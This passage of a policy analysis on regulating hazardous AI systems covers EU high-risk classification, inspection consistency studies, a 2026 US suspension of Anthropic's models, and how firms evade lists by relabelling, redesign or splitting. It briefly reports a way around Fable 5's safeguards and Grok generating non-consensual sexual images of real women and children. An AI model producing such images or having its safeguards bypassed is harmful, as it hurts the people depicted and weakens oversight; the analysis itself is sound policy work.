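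The high-risk share of all 628 startups is between 23 and 34 per cent, depending on how the unclear cases are classified, which is a much narrower range than in 2023. The final wording may have narrowed the range, but the researchers also changed the sample and the method, and an AI-assisted procedure may give a confident answer where a committee would have recorded a doubt. A fair test would have separate groups classify the same systems under the old and new texts.

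### Guidelines for the European list

The Act required the Commission to explain its classification rules with practical examples. The guidelines were due by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*), but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. Consultation on the draft was initially to close on 23 June, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* gives a closing date of 23 July and says the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

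The draft settles some doubts. In 2023, appliedAI asked which definition of "safety component" to use, since laws on lifts and other products have their own. For systems covered through such product laws, only the AI Act's definition counts under the draft, according to Mondaq's *Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* reports that the draft also explains how to treat human involvement, complex systems, and agentic systems, which carry out tasks with some independence.

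The July amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls its changes more cosmetic than real and says that they mainly gave Brussels more time. The delay still has some value for predictability. If the Commission adopts the guidelines on schedule, companies will have nearly a year to read them before the Annex III duties begin. Without the delay, those duties would have started in August 2026, while the guidelines were still in draft.

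A list of eight areas has therefore needed an amendment and draft guidelines, and a court can still overrule the guidelines. A catastrophic carve-out with three or four entries would need less explanation. But its drafters shouldn't assume that an entry that looks specific will be clear to developers.

### Nursing homes in Australia and the United States

Evidence on whether officials agree with each other comes from nursing-home inspections, which Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) compared in Australia and the United States in *The Politics of Legalism*. They expected detailed American rules to produce more consistent results than broad Australian standards, but came to believe the opposite. They say data on consistency are very rare, partly because agencies fear that defence lawyers would use evidence of arbitrary decisions.

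In 1987 Australia adopted 31 nursing home standards that the government had negotiated with the industry, unions and consumer groups. One required a "homelike environment", and another required staff to respect residents' dignity. Critics dismissed the standards as platitudes, and the Braithwaites agreed at the time. By 1986 American inspectors had more than 500 federal standards to check, and most had over a thousand once state rules were included.

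The Australian study used a quota sample of 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. A government team of two or three people inspected each home for an average of six and a half hours, while an experienced nurse inspected it alone. The team and the nurse each rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required", and did not discuss the standards until they had finished. They gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88 per cent of homes, and in 94 per cent after discussing their differences. Their total scores for each home had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 is perfect consistency.

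The American figures come from three earlier studies.

| Study | Homes | Time between the two inspections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin project | 20 | 30.5 days on average | Both teams cited 8% of 437 deficiencies |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of deficiencies |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | Second team repeated 25% of the first team's citations |

These numbers are much lower than the Australian ones, but they measure something different. Suppose two American teams check 500 rules and cite 20 breaches each, with 5 citations in common. The second team has repeated 25 per cent of the first team's citations, as in Tennessee. The Australian study's method would also count the 465 rules that neither team cited as agreements, so the teams would agree on 470 of the 500 rules, or 94 per cent.

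The Braithwaites answer part of this well. American team leaders often ticked "met" for all the remaining rules without reading them, so most of those 465 agreements would mean very little. Fewer than half the Australian homes met 12 of the 31 standards, and the raters there agreed about failures as often as about passes, so their agreement was not just a result of every home passing. The Australian consistency therefore looks real, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers counted. The gap also shrinks when both American teams visit together.

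### Why the broad standards worked

The Braithwaites observed 59 inspections in Australia and 44 in the United States, and explain the difference mainly by how much inspectors could keep in mind. An Australian team could discuss the evidence on all 31 standards, and it had to explain its ratings to the home's managers. American inspectors formed a general impression of what was wrong and then searched for a rule to cite. One team might cite the wrongful restraint of a resident under the rule on restraints, and another under the rule on freedom of movement. The added rules were meant to limit inspectors' discretion, but they gave inspectors more to choose from.

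Telling inspectors how to check also created problems. When inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, managers wheeled in sleeping residents to raise the number. Until 1990 inspectors had to examine a random sample of residents, and the Braithwaites repeatedly saw inspectors cheat on the sampling, sometimes to save time and sometimes to include a resident who plainly needed help.

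Australian inspectors asked what residents wanted. Two inspectors can agree on whether the people in a home like their meals, even if they may never agree on what good food is. About 93 per cent of the country's directors of nursing had also attended a course on the standards. When the Braithwaites asked 410 directors to rate their own homes, the directors agreed with the inspectors 92 per cent of the time on average.

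The paper acknowledges that its main hypothesis may be wrong, since every study had design flaws and none was large. The Australian comparison tested consistency within two states, and the paper's own fieldwork suggested serious differences between states. A longer rulebook also creates more ways to record the same problem under different headings, so some of the inconsistency is statistical.

Inspectors can also agree with each other and be wrong. The Australians reliably found problems visible on a fairly shallow inspection, but just as reliably missed some deeper ones. American inspectors watched nurses give out medicines and often found error rates of 10 per cent or more, a problem the initial Australian visits did not pick up. This is a serious weakness if the method is to be copied for catastrophic hazards. Two AI inspectors who talk to a virology company's staff and read its policies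 might agree that its model is harmless, when a week of testing would have shown otherwise.

The conditions that made the Australian standards work are also mostly missing for AI. Inspectors saw many homes, shared a training in nursing, and could interview the people the rules protected. An AI regulator cannot interview the future victims of a pandemic and may see only one climate planner in a decade. The study is evidence against a schedule with hundreds of entries, but only weak evidence against one with four. Its most useful suggestion is probably that assessors of an AI system should write down the evidence for and against coverage, discuss it with each other and explain the result to the developer. Disagreements in the study arose as often from different information as from different readings of the standards, so pooling evidence could help however the clause is worded.

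### Experiments with judges and language models

A UK government paper on goals-based and rules-based regulation found little empirical work that systematically examines the two approaches. It also found that pure versions of either are rare, because governments add guidelines to goals and exceptions to rules.

In a controlled experiment, the law professors Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann tested whether rules constrain judges more than standards do. They gave 61 American federal judges a realistic file about a car accident and 50 minutes to decide the case. They varied whether the judges had to apply a rule or a standard, which outcome the law favoured, and which party was more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard. With eight versions of the case and fewer than eight judges for each,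 the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the evidence was weaker than one would expect from lawyers' usual assumption that rules produce more uniform decisions.

The law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran later repeated the experiment using OpenAI's GPT-5 instead of judges. The model reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52 per cent of the time for the judges. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones are presumably at least as good at this kind of task.

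A regulator could therefore use language models to sort applications, and the study of 628 startups already used one this way. The models would probably do best on questions like those in the accident case, where the file contains the facts and lawyers can identify a correct answer. They would be good at checking whether a system's documents match an entry on a list. They would probably do less well at judging whether a protein model raises the yearly chance of a pandemic by 1 in 100,000, because the file doesn't contain the answer and examiners have no known correct answer to check the model's against.

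If every developer asked the same model whether the carve-out applied, they would all repeat its mistakes and miss the same hazards. Officials could reduce that risk by using several models, checking a random sample by hand, and sending every case where the models disagree to a specialist.

### Two models withdrawn without a published test

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked AI companies to let the US government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. The order applied to "covered frontier models" but did not define them, either by listing hazardous domains or by setting a published standard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies were to write the definition within 60 days and use a classified test of cyber capabilities to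 decide which models qualified. Participation was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, Anthropic received a government letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

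Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specifics about the security concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same, and that nearly all new releases would stop if officials withdrew every company's models over such narrow weaknesses.

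The argument was about the baseline. No published rule specified whether the government would compare Fable 5 with textbooks or with rival models, so Anthropic could not have settled the question before release.

The government's side deserves some weight. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Amazon researchers reportedly found the weakness, and an unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. Officials may also have had intelligence they couldn't publish. Still, more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's view that the capability was not unique to Fable 5.

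The Commerce Department relaxed the controls in stages. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Tech Policy Press) reports that about two weeks after the first letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 because he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July. The models had been off the open market for nearly three weeks.

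The legal basis for the decision was also new. Export law normally governs transfers of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described extending it to the mere use of a model as unprecedented. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) said the directive failed to adhere to the rule of law.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although none does alone. The Center is an advocacy group and a harsh critic of Trump, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its stronger complaint is that a government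 with secret criteria could favour one company over another without outsiders being able to tell.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, again described the result as de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare. He listed questions that were still open, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

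Even a vague general standard has advantages over this. A developer can argue that its system doesn't meet the standard, and a judge can check the decision against the standard's wording. The combined draft also requires written reasons, from which Anthropic would have learned whether it had to repair one weakness or prove that no similar weakness existed.

A regulator can keep its test questions secret without hiding which models it will test. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a screen, based on computing power or capabilities, so developers know whether the government will review their model. For narrow systems, the schedule could serve as that screen. The coronavirus company would know from the biology entry to expect an examination, even if it couldn't see the questions.

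## Preventing evasion by redescribing a system's domain

The coronavirus company can also learn from a published entry what it would have to change to avoid the examination. It could change only how it describes the product, or it could alter the product until a more convenient description became true, and each tactic requires a different defence.

### Relabelling, redesign and splitting

If the virology company relabels its model a vaccine-design assistant, the new name may be enough to avoid a list entry that names a field or a stated use. An entry that names a capability still covers the model, because the model can still do the same things.

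In a redesign, a company changes its system just enough to put it outside an entry. The sample biology entry covers models trained on data from a scheduled pathogen, so a company could leave that data out of training and try to keep the capability. The new description is then true, which makes redesign harder to police than relabelling. Some redesigns are what the drafter wanted. For example, a company makes its vulnerability finder safer if it removes the attack-writing function to qualify for the exclusion.

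Splitting divides a covered function among parts that no entry covers. The sample cyber entry applies only to a system that both finds unknown flaws and produces working attacks on them. A company could sell one product that finds flaws and another that writes an attack for any flaw the customer supplies. Neither product meets both conditions, but a customer who buys the two can do everything the entry describes.

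### Chemists and the drug schedules

American drug law relies on lists, called schedules, and sellers have been getting around them for decades. *Ending the Creation of "Legal" Synthetic Drugs* (Brisson, 2020) describes how chemists watch which variants of a drug the government lists, then alter the molecule again to create a new "legal" one.

Congress responded in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act. The Act treats an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug, the most restricted kind, if it is intended for human consumption and meets two conditions. Its chemical structure must be substantially similar to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. Its effect on the nervous system must also be substantially similar to or stronger than such a drug's, or the seller must claim or intend that it is.

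*McFadden v. United States* (2015) involved an attempt at relabelling. Stephen McFadden supplied a Virginia video store with white powders called bath salts and compared them to cocaine and crystal meth. He often labelled them "not for human consumption", and some labels stated that the packets contained no listed drugs or their analogues. A jury still convicted him on all nine counts.

The U.S. Supreme Court then held that, to convict a seller, prosecutors must prove he knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They can show either that he knew the drug laws covered the substance, even if he didn't know what it was, or that he knew which substance it was and which features made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. The trial judge hadn't fully explained this to the jury, so the Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the mistake mattered.

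McFadden also argued that the Act should be read more narrowly to save it from vagueness. The Court rejected this argument, partly because a knowledge requirement reduces vagueness. An AI clause covering similar systems would also be less open to a vagueness challenge if it punished only developers who knew the facts that made their systems similar.

Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with the result but doubted that knowing a substance's identity is enough. He noted that dextromethorphan and hydrocodone are both cough suppressants and both recreational drugs, but only hydrocodone is controlled. Similarly, a developer could know exactly what its model does without knowing that the schedule covers it.

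The phrase "substantially similar" has caused more trouble. One defendant, Long, argued that most scientists saw no substantial similarity between the structures of two synthetic drugs, XLR-11 and JWH-018. The judge in *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* left the question to a jury and quoted an earlier ruling that a defendant can't know a substance's status for certain in advance.

Different juries can disagree about the same molecule. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025) reports that juries have reached inconsistent results, and the Congressional Research Service (2024) says the Justice Department finds these prosecutions burdensome. In a brief for *McFadden*, NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, complained that appeals courts were applying several different tests of similarity. Defence lawyers have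 an interest in saying so, but prosecutors have complained about these cases too.

### Banning a whole class

For fentanyl, a powerful opioid, the government moved from a similarity test to a chemical definition. In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used an emergency power to put a class of "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I. The class covers unlisted chemicals that differ from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of structural change. The U.S. Congress made the control permanent in the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025).

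The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) explains that the attorney general may publish a list of fentanyl-related substances, but a substance that fits the definition is illegal even if it isn't listed. An AI regulator could likewise publish examples of systems that fit a general definition of hazard. The examples would help honest developers, and nobody could use a system's absence from them as a defence.

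The class order's effect on the market is hard to judge. *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that law enforcement reports of unlisted fentanyl analogues fell from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019, a drop of 89 per cent. But the DEA had listed 11 analogues by name shortly before the class order, and the later figure leaves out 5,065 reports of those 11. If the earlier figure included them, which seems likely, the like-for-like drop was about 17 per cent. The GAO did not determine what caused the decrease.

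A class can also include harmless members. This one contains thousands of chemicals, many of which nobody has studied, and health officials told GAO they weren't certain they could ever evaluate all of them. Civil rights groups worried that people could go to prison over substances that have no effect.

Sellers can also switch to drugs outside a controlled class. China controlled nitazenes, another family of synthetic opioids, as a class in July 2025. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2026) reports that detections of orphines, a structurally distinct family, then increased. The most commonly reported orphine is more potent than fentanyl, and laboratories have found it in 78 deaths. It had been spreading since 2024, though, so the Chinese ban can't fully explain the increase.

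### The UK's general ban

The British parliament tried to stop chemists from evading its list of banned drugs by defining a ban in terms of a substance's effect. Since May 2016, the Psychoactive Substances Act has prohibited the supply, for human consumption, of any substance that can produce a psychoactive effect, apart from exempt ones such as alcohol and caffeine. The older Misuse of Drugs Act still lists particular drugs and carries heavier penalties.

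The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that open sales had largely ended. Police identified 332 shops that had stopped selling the new drugs. Of 104 websites selling them from Britain, 17 said they had moved to other EU countries, and only three of the rest were still active by August 2017. The share of people aged 16 to 59 in England and Wales who had used such a drug in the past year fell from 0.7 to 0.4 per cent. The reviewers had no comparison group because the ban applied everywhere at once. They still thought the ban had probably caused the fall, since overall drug use hadn't declined.

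However, the government's testing programme still identified eight new substances in 2016/17, the same number as the year before. Street dealers took over much of the trade, and prisoners used synthetic cannabinoids at least as much as before. Use of nitrous oxide, which the Act also covers, barely changed.

One explanation the Home Office gave is that chemists may still have wanted to avoid the older lists because those carried heavier penalties. The combined draft gives AI developers a similar reason to avoid listing. The general standard applies to unlisted systems too, but their developers keep the safe harbour until a letter arrives. A drafter can weaken this incentive by making the duties after notice as heavy as those for listed systems.

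The other explanation was that chemists design drugs for a world market, so one country's ban does little to discourage them. Europe's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), recorded 50 new substances in 2025, about half the 101 that its predecessor recorded in 2014. Worldwide, UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) counts 755 new psychoactive substances on the market in 2024, of which 118 were new that year. UNODC (2026) puts the total ever reported at 1,525 by August 2026 and says that these substances last less than two years on average in a national market.

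### Chips designed for the threshold

Large companies behaved the same way under export controls on AI chips, while obeying the law. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to China. The main rule applied only to chips with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a data transfer rate with other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The score is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 624 × 8 = 4,992.

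Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the A100's processing power but reduced its data transfer rate to 400 gigabytes per second. It then made the H800, a version of the faster H100 with a similarly reduced transfer rate. Chinese customers could buy both without a licence, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

The department revised the rule in October 2023, dropping the transfer rate so that a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also added lower thresholds that took into account performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It did this to prevent splitting, in which a buyer combines many small, efficient chips to do the work of a few banned ones.

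| Nvidia chip | Score | Transfer rate (GB per second) | Licence under the 2022 thresholds | Licence under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 after the revision. One new threshold was a score of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, and the H20's score was 32 points too low. Another was a score of 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2, and the H20's density was about 2.9. The chip was much weaker than the H100 at training models, but it had faster memory, which is valuable for running them. In April 2025 officials told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence after all. Three months later the company said the government had promised to grant the licences.

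The 2023 rule also left some room for relabelling. Chips that a company neither designs nor markets for data centres need a licence only if they score at least 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, scores about 5,300, so the company made a version for China that scores about 4,700. That version would have needed a licence if Nvidia had marketed it for data centres.

Calling all this evasion would be unfair, because the department chose the numbers and a company that builds a slower chip to comply has arguably done what the rule required. The original mistake was to exempt any chip that fell below either threshold, when processing power alone was enough to make it useful for AI. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI, she would control it the next day.

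### An anti-abuse standard behind a simple rule

Raimondo's threat worked like an anti-abuse standard, which lets officials look past the form of a transaction to its substance. The law professor David Weisbach defended such standards in *Formalism in the Tax Law*. Every simple rule fits some unusual transactions badly, and those transactions become common once taxpayers rearrange their affairs to exploit the gap. An anti-abuse standard lets legislators keep the rule short instead of adding a provision for each gap, which would lengthen the code and create new gaps.

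A list of hazardous AI domains has the same weakness. In the earlier example, the list covered 8 of 10 hazardous systems. Suppose approval costs a developer 2 million dollars, and redesigning a system to escape the list costs 300,000 dollars. If five of the eight developers redesign their systems without making them any less dangerous, the list misses seven systems instead of two. If each missed system carries an expected loss of 10 million dollars, the total expected loss from missed systems rises from 20 million to 70 million dollars.

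Under an added standard, a developer caught redesigning a system to avoid an entry would have to pay for approval anyway, plus a fine of 3 million dollars. If officials catch a share *p* of these developers, redesign costs an average of 0.3 + 5*p* million dollars, which exceeds the 2 million for approval once *p* passes 34 per cent. Officials can therefore deter redesign without catching everyone, at least when the developer's motive is money.

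The standard brings back some of the uncertainty that the list was meant to remove. *The Substantive Canons of Tax Law* (Choi 2019) finds that multi-factor anti-abuse tests have produced inconsistency and confusion in tax law. A developer that leaves scheduled pathogens out of its training data because it has no use for them could face the same accusation of evasion as one that does so to avoid a licence.

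Limiting the standard to design choices made mainly to avoid a list entry would protect honest developers, but officials would need evidence of motive, such as internal messages or a feature that makes no commercial sense. They would still need the general hazard standard for dangerous systems that fall outside the list by accident.

Another complaint is that these standards let officials disregard the form a taxpayer chose, while the taxpayer usually can't. In *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*, Levmore (1999) replies that such one-way rules are ordinary. An airline may give away the seat of a passenger who checks in late, yet it owes the passenger nothing when the plane is late. That is a fair defence for tax, where the worst result is usually a larger bill. An AI carve-out can be more symmetrical, because the combined draft already lets developers of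 listed systems prove that their systems are safe.

Levmore also suggests hiding part of the rule. A government could announce that a tax break requires holding an asset for somewhere between three months and five years, and reveal the exact period after the year ends. Anyone who holds the asset for five years is sure to qualify, and nobody can design a transaction around the exact line. An AI regulator could similarly withhold the exact number of megawatts a grid controller may switch, but only if the penalties are modest, because it would be indefensible to imprison someone for passing a threshold they had no way to know.

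### A grid controller sold as an advisory tool

The sample grid entry covers an AI system that switches equipment on a large transmission network "without a person approving each command". A company with such a controller would rather sell it as an advisory tool, which the entry doesn't cover. It has three ways to try:

- In the relabelled version, the brochure calls the software an "operator's adviser", but it still sends commands by itself.
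- In the redesigned version, a person in the control room must press a button to approve each command. On a busy day there are 1,200 commands an hour, which leaves three seconds for each.
- In the split version, the AI system only writes recommendations, and a partner company sells a simple script that carries out whatever it receives. The script isn't AI, and the AI switches nothing.

The entry already covers the relabelled version because it depends on what the software does to the network. To cover the redesigned version, the drafter could require approval by a person with enough time and information to reject the command. Inspectors could check this in a simulator by mixing 50 harmful recommendations with ordinary ones. If the staff approve 45 of the harmful ones, their approval is a formality. To cover the split version, the entry should treat parts as one system if their suppliers sell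 them to work together. An entry for any system "able to control a network if connected" would be simpler, but it would also cover a tool that engineers use only to plan next month's maintenance, because somebody could attach a script to it too.

The split version's developer can say that customers choose to connect the script. A drafter can answer by counting any use that the developer promotes or should reasonably expect. The EU's AI Act goes partway, since it defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's sales materials and statements. The expected use is fairly obvious if the recommendations come in a format that only switching equipment reads, or if the developer earns a commission on the script. It is undeniable if 30 of the developer's 40 customers have connected the two, but that evidence comes only after the product is running on 30 networks.

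**An analogue clause.** The drafter could add a version of the 1986 drug law:

*A system that matches no entry counts as listed if it does substantially the same job as a listed system and could cause harm of the same kind and gravity, and if its developer knows the facts that make this so.*

The "substantially the same job" clause plausibly covers the redesigned and split versions, and the developer can't escape by saying it had never read the clause. It would never have covered the climate planner, whose job is nothing like a listed system's. Two courts could still disagree about what counts as "substantially the same job", as juries have about molecules, so the regulator should decide once for each type of product, publish the decision and apply it to later cases.

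Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a customer or anyone else who changes the intended purpose of a system already on the market so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. A network operator that connects a genuine advisory tool to its switches would probably take on these duties, which is sensible because the operator made the dangerous decision. The rule does not address the relabelled and redesigned versions, because the developer made those changes itself.

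Article 25 is also too generous to the developer of the split version. The original provider stops being the provider of that system. It must normally give the new provider information and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a notice could serve much the same purpose as McFadden's labels. A catastrophic carve-out should keep the original developer responsible alongside the operator whenever the developer expected the change.

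**Registering claims.** Under the AI Act, providers register when they claim that a listed system qualifies for an exemption. The adviser's developer would claim that its product was never on the list, so it wouldn't have to register. A carve-out could close this gap by requiring anyone who sells AI for large transmission networks and considers it uncovered to file a one-page public statement. The developer would state which words of the list entry its product doesn't meet, and what would make the product meet them. For the redesigned version, it would have to disclose that a person approves 1,200 commands an hour. Competitors who had paid for approval would have an incentive to check these statements.

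**Burden of proof.** The combined draft makes a developer prove safety once its system matches an entry, so this developer's best strategy is to dispute the match. The drafter could require anyone who registers a claim to prove the fact it depends on if the regulator challenges the claim. A company with a genuine advisory tool could do this easily, with records showing that the software has no link to the switches and that staff often reject its advice. The developer of the redesigned version would need good simulator results. The developer of the split version would have to show that its customers don't use the script, and would lose if most of them do. The burden should cover only facts the developer controls, since a ten-person firm can't prove that nobody will ever misuse its product.

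### Gaming the general standard

A developer who wants to escape a general hazard standard will try to lower the risk estimates. Assessor A's three estimates give the virology model an expected toll of one death a year, ten times the limit. If the company's own assessor divides each estimate by 2.2, the expected toll falls to about 0.09 and the model passes. None of these changes looks implausible, because experts disagree about each step by much more than a factor of 2.2.

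People can also underestimate risk without meaning to deceive anyone. After the shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

A company can commission several risk assessments and submit only the one with the lowest estimate, so the regulator should require all of them or choose the assessor itself. A company can also evade a general standard by splitting a system into two products that are each under the limit but exceed it together. To prevent this, the regulator has to add up the risks of products that customers use as a set.

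The regulator can also publish its own figures for anything that depends little on the particular system, such as how often a capable attacker tries. With that estimate fixed at 1 in 10, the virology company would have to divide each of its other two estimates by about 3.2 to pass. Both estimates concern its own model, and an examiner can test at least the one about safeguards.

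## Keeping a list up to date

A list of hazardous domains would go out of date even if no developer tried to evade it, because researchers would discover new dangers and find that some listed ones were harmless. The drafter has to decide who may change the list, what they must show, who can block a change and how long the process takes. Existing lists differ widely on all four points.

| List | Who starts a change | What they must show | Who can block it | Time |
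|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, new use in a listed area | European Commission | Risk at least equal to that of the listed uses | European Parliament or Council | Usually three to six months after the Commission acts |
| EU AI Act, new area or new ban | European Commission, by proposing a law | No fixed legal test | European Parliament or Council | 11 months from scandal to ban in the case below |
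| Stockholm Convention on long-lived pollutants | Any member government | The chemical persists, builds up in living things, travels far and does harm | Member governments | 3 to 11 years from nomination to listing for the chemicals below |
| US export controls on emerging technology | Commerce Department, with other departments | The technology is essential to national security | No outside body | Almost six years for quantum computers |
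| US emergency drug scheduling | Attorney general | An imminent hazard to public safety | No outside body | 30 days' notice |

### New uses but not new areas

Article 7 of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows the Commission to add a use to Annex III without a new law if the use meets two conditions. The system must be intended for one of the annex's eight areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of uses already listed. In judging that risk, the Commission weighs eleven criteria, including whether the system has already caused harm and whether the outcome can easily be reversed.

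The Commission could therefore probably add software that manages the charging of two million electric cars, since electricity supply already falls within a listed area. It couldn't add the virology model, the vulnerability finder or the climate planner, because none fits any of the eight areas.

After the Commission adopts a change, either Parliament or the Council (the national governments) can stop it by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. To remove a use, the Commission must find that it no longer poses any significant risk and that deleting it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection, so the list will probably grow more easily than it shrinks.

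Under *Article 112*, the European Commission must check the listed uses and the banned practices once a year, but it need not review the area headings, including whether to add new ones, until August 2028, and after that only every four years. The Commission can propose a new law at any time, but if a hazard outside the eight areas became clear in September 2028, the next scheduled review of the headings would be almost four years away.

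The July 2026 amendment left Articles 7 and 112, the entries in Annex III, and the periods for objecting to a change as they were. But it postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 7 to 2 December 2027. On a plain reading, the Commission can't use its quick route before then. The first five-year grant of this power began in August 2024, so two-thirds of it will have passed by that date.

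### The first annual review

The European Commission missed the August 2025 deadline for its first annual review, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. It adopted its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) on 20 May 2026. Most of the national governments that took part saw no need to change either list, largely because the rules had hardly begun to apply.

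The Commission had also received 547 responses to a public consultation and analysed 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, drawn from an international database built mostly from news reports. It examined about 30 per cent of the incidents in detail and set aside those that were only hypothetical, meaning that nobody had yet come to harm. Excluding hypothetical harm is reasonable when deciding whether to list software for marking exams, but it would leave a review of catastrophic hazards with almost no cases to examine.

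Two of the suggestions are relevant to the example systems. One government asked the Commission to consider banning AI intended to develop or distribute malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought existing law probably covered the risk and left the idea for further monitoring. Several respondents wanted the infrastructure entry to cover both safety components and systems that keep a network running, which would help bring the grid controller under the entry. The Commission decided to monitor that suggestion too.

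The report did identify one clear gap. The Act did not ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. But Parliament and the Council had agreed to close that gap 13 days before the Commission reported it.

### Eleven months to ban an app

Public pressure had started that change well before the review was finished. On 31 December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in real photographs. The Decoder reports that the surge in requests came after X's owner, Elon Musk, used Grok to make a picture of himself in a bikini and shared it. X restricted the feature on 8 January. Eunews reports an estimate that Grok produced 3 million sexually explicit images in eleven days.

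| Date | Step | Days since the scandal began |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | The flood of images begins | 0 |
| 15 January 2026 | 57 members of the European Parliament call for a ban | 15 |
| 13 March | The Council adds a ban to its version of a pending bill | 72 |
| 26 March | Parliament adopts its own version with a ban | 85 |
| 7 May | Parliament and the Council agree on the text | 127 |
| 8 July | Their presidents sign the law | 189 |
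| 27 July | The law enters into force | 208 |
| 2 December | The ban applies | 336 |

This is fast for European legislation, and some of the speed was luck. On 19 November 2025, six weeks before the scandal, the Commission had proposed a bill to amend the AI Act, which did not include a ban. The bill postponed duties that would otherwise begin in August 2026, so legislators wanted to finish it before then. Supporters of a ban could therefore add it to a bill that legislators already wanted to pass quickly. France and Spain championed the ban, and The Next Web reports that Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole bill without it. Even so, the members leading Parliament's work on the bill left a ban out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*.

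Almost half of the 336 days came after the signing, to give companies time to adapt. Enforcement may take even longer. In June a national regulator told Tech Policy Press that officials hadn't fully worked out who would enforce the ban (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*).

The count also starts late, because the hazard appeared in June 2019 with DeepNude, an app that removed women's clothes from photographs. The app closed within days after a public outcry. Counted from its release, the regulatory lag was about seven and a half years. Other laws covered part of the harm in the meantime, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X under one of them, the Digital Services Act. But legislators banned these apps in the AI Act only after millions of images had made the problem obvious. An equally clear warning about the virology model might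 come only from a pandemic.

### The American effort to list emerging technologies

In August 2018, Congress tried to anticipate security risks by passing the Export Control Reform Act. The law required the executive branch to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and control their export. Officials had to consider whether other countries were developing each technology, how a control would affect American research, and whether the control would work. They also had to invite public comment.

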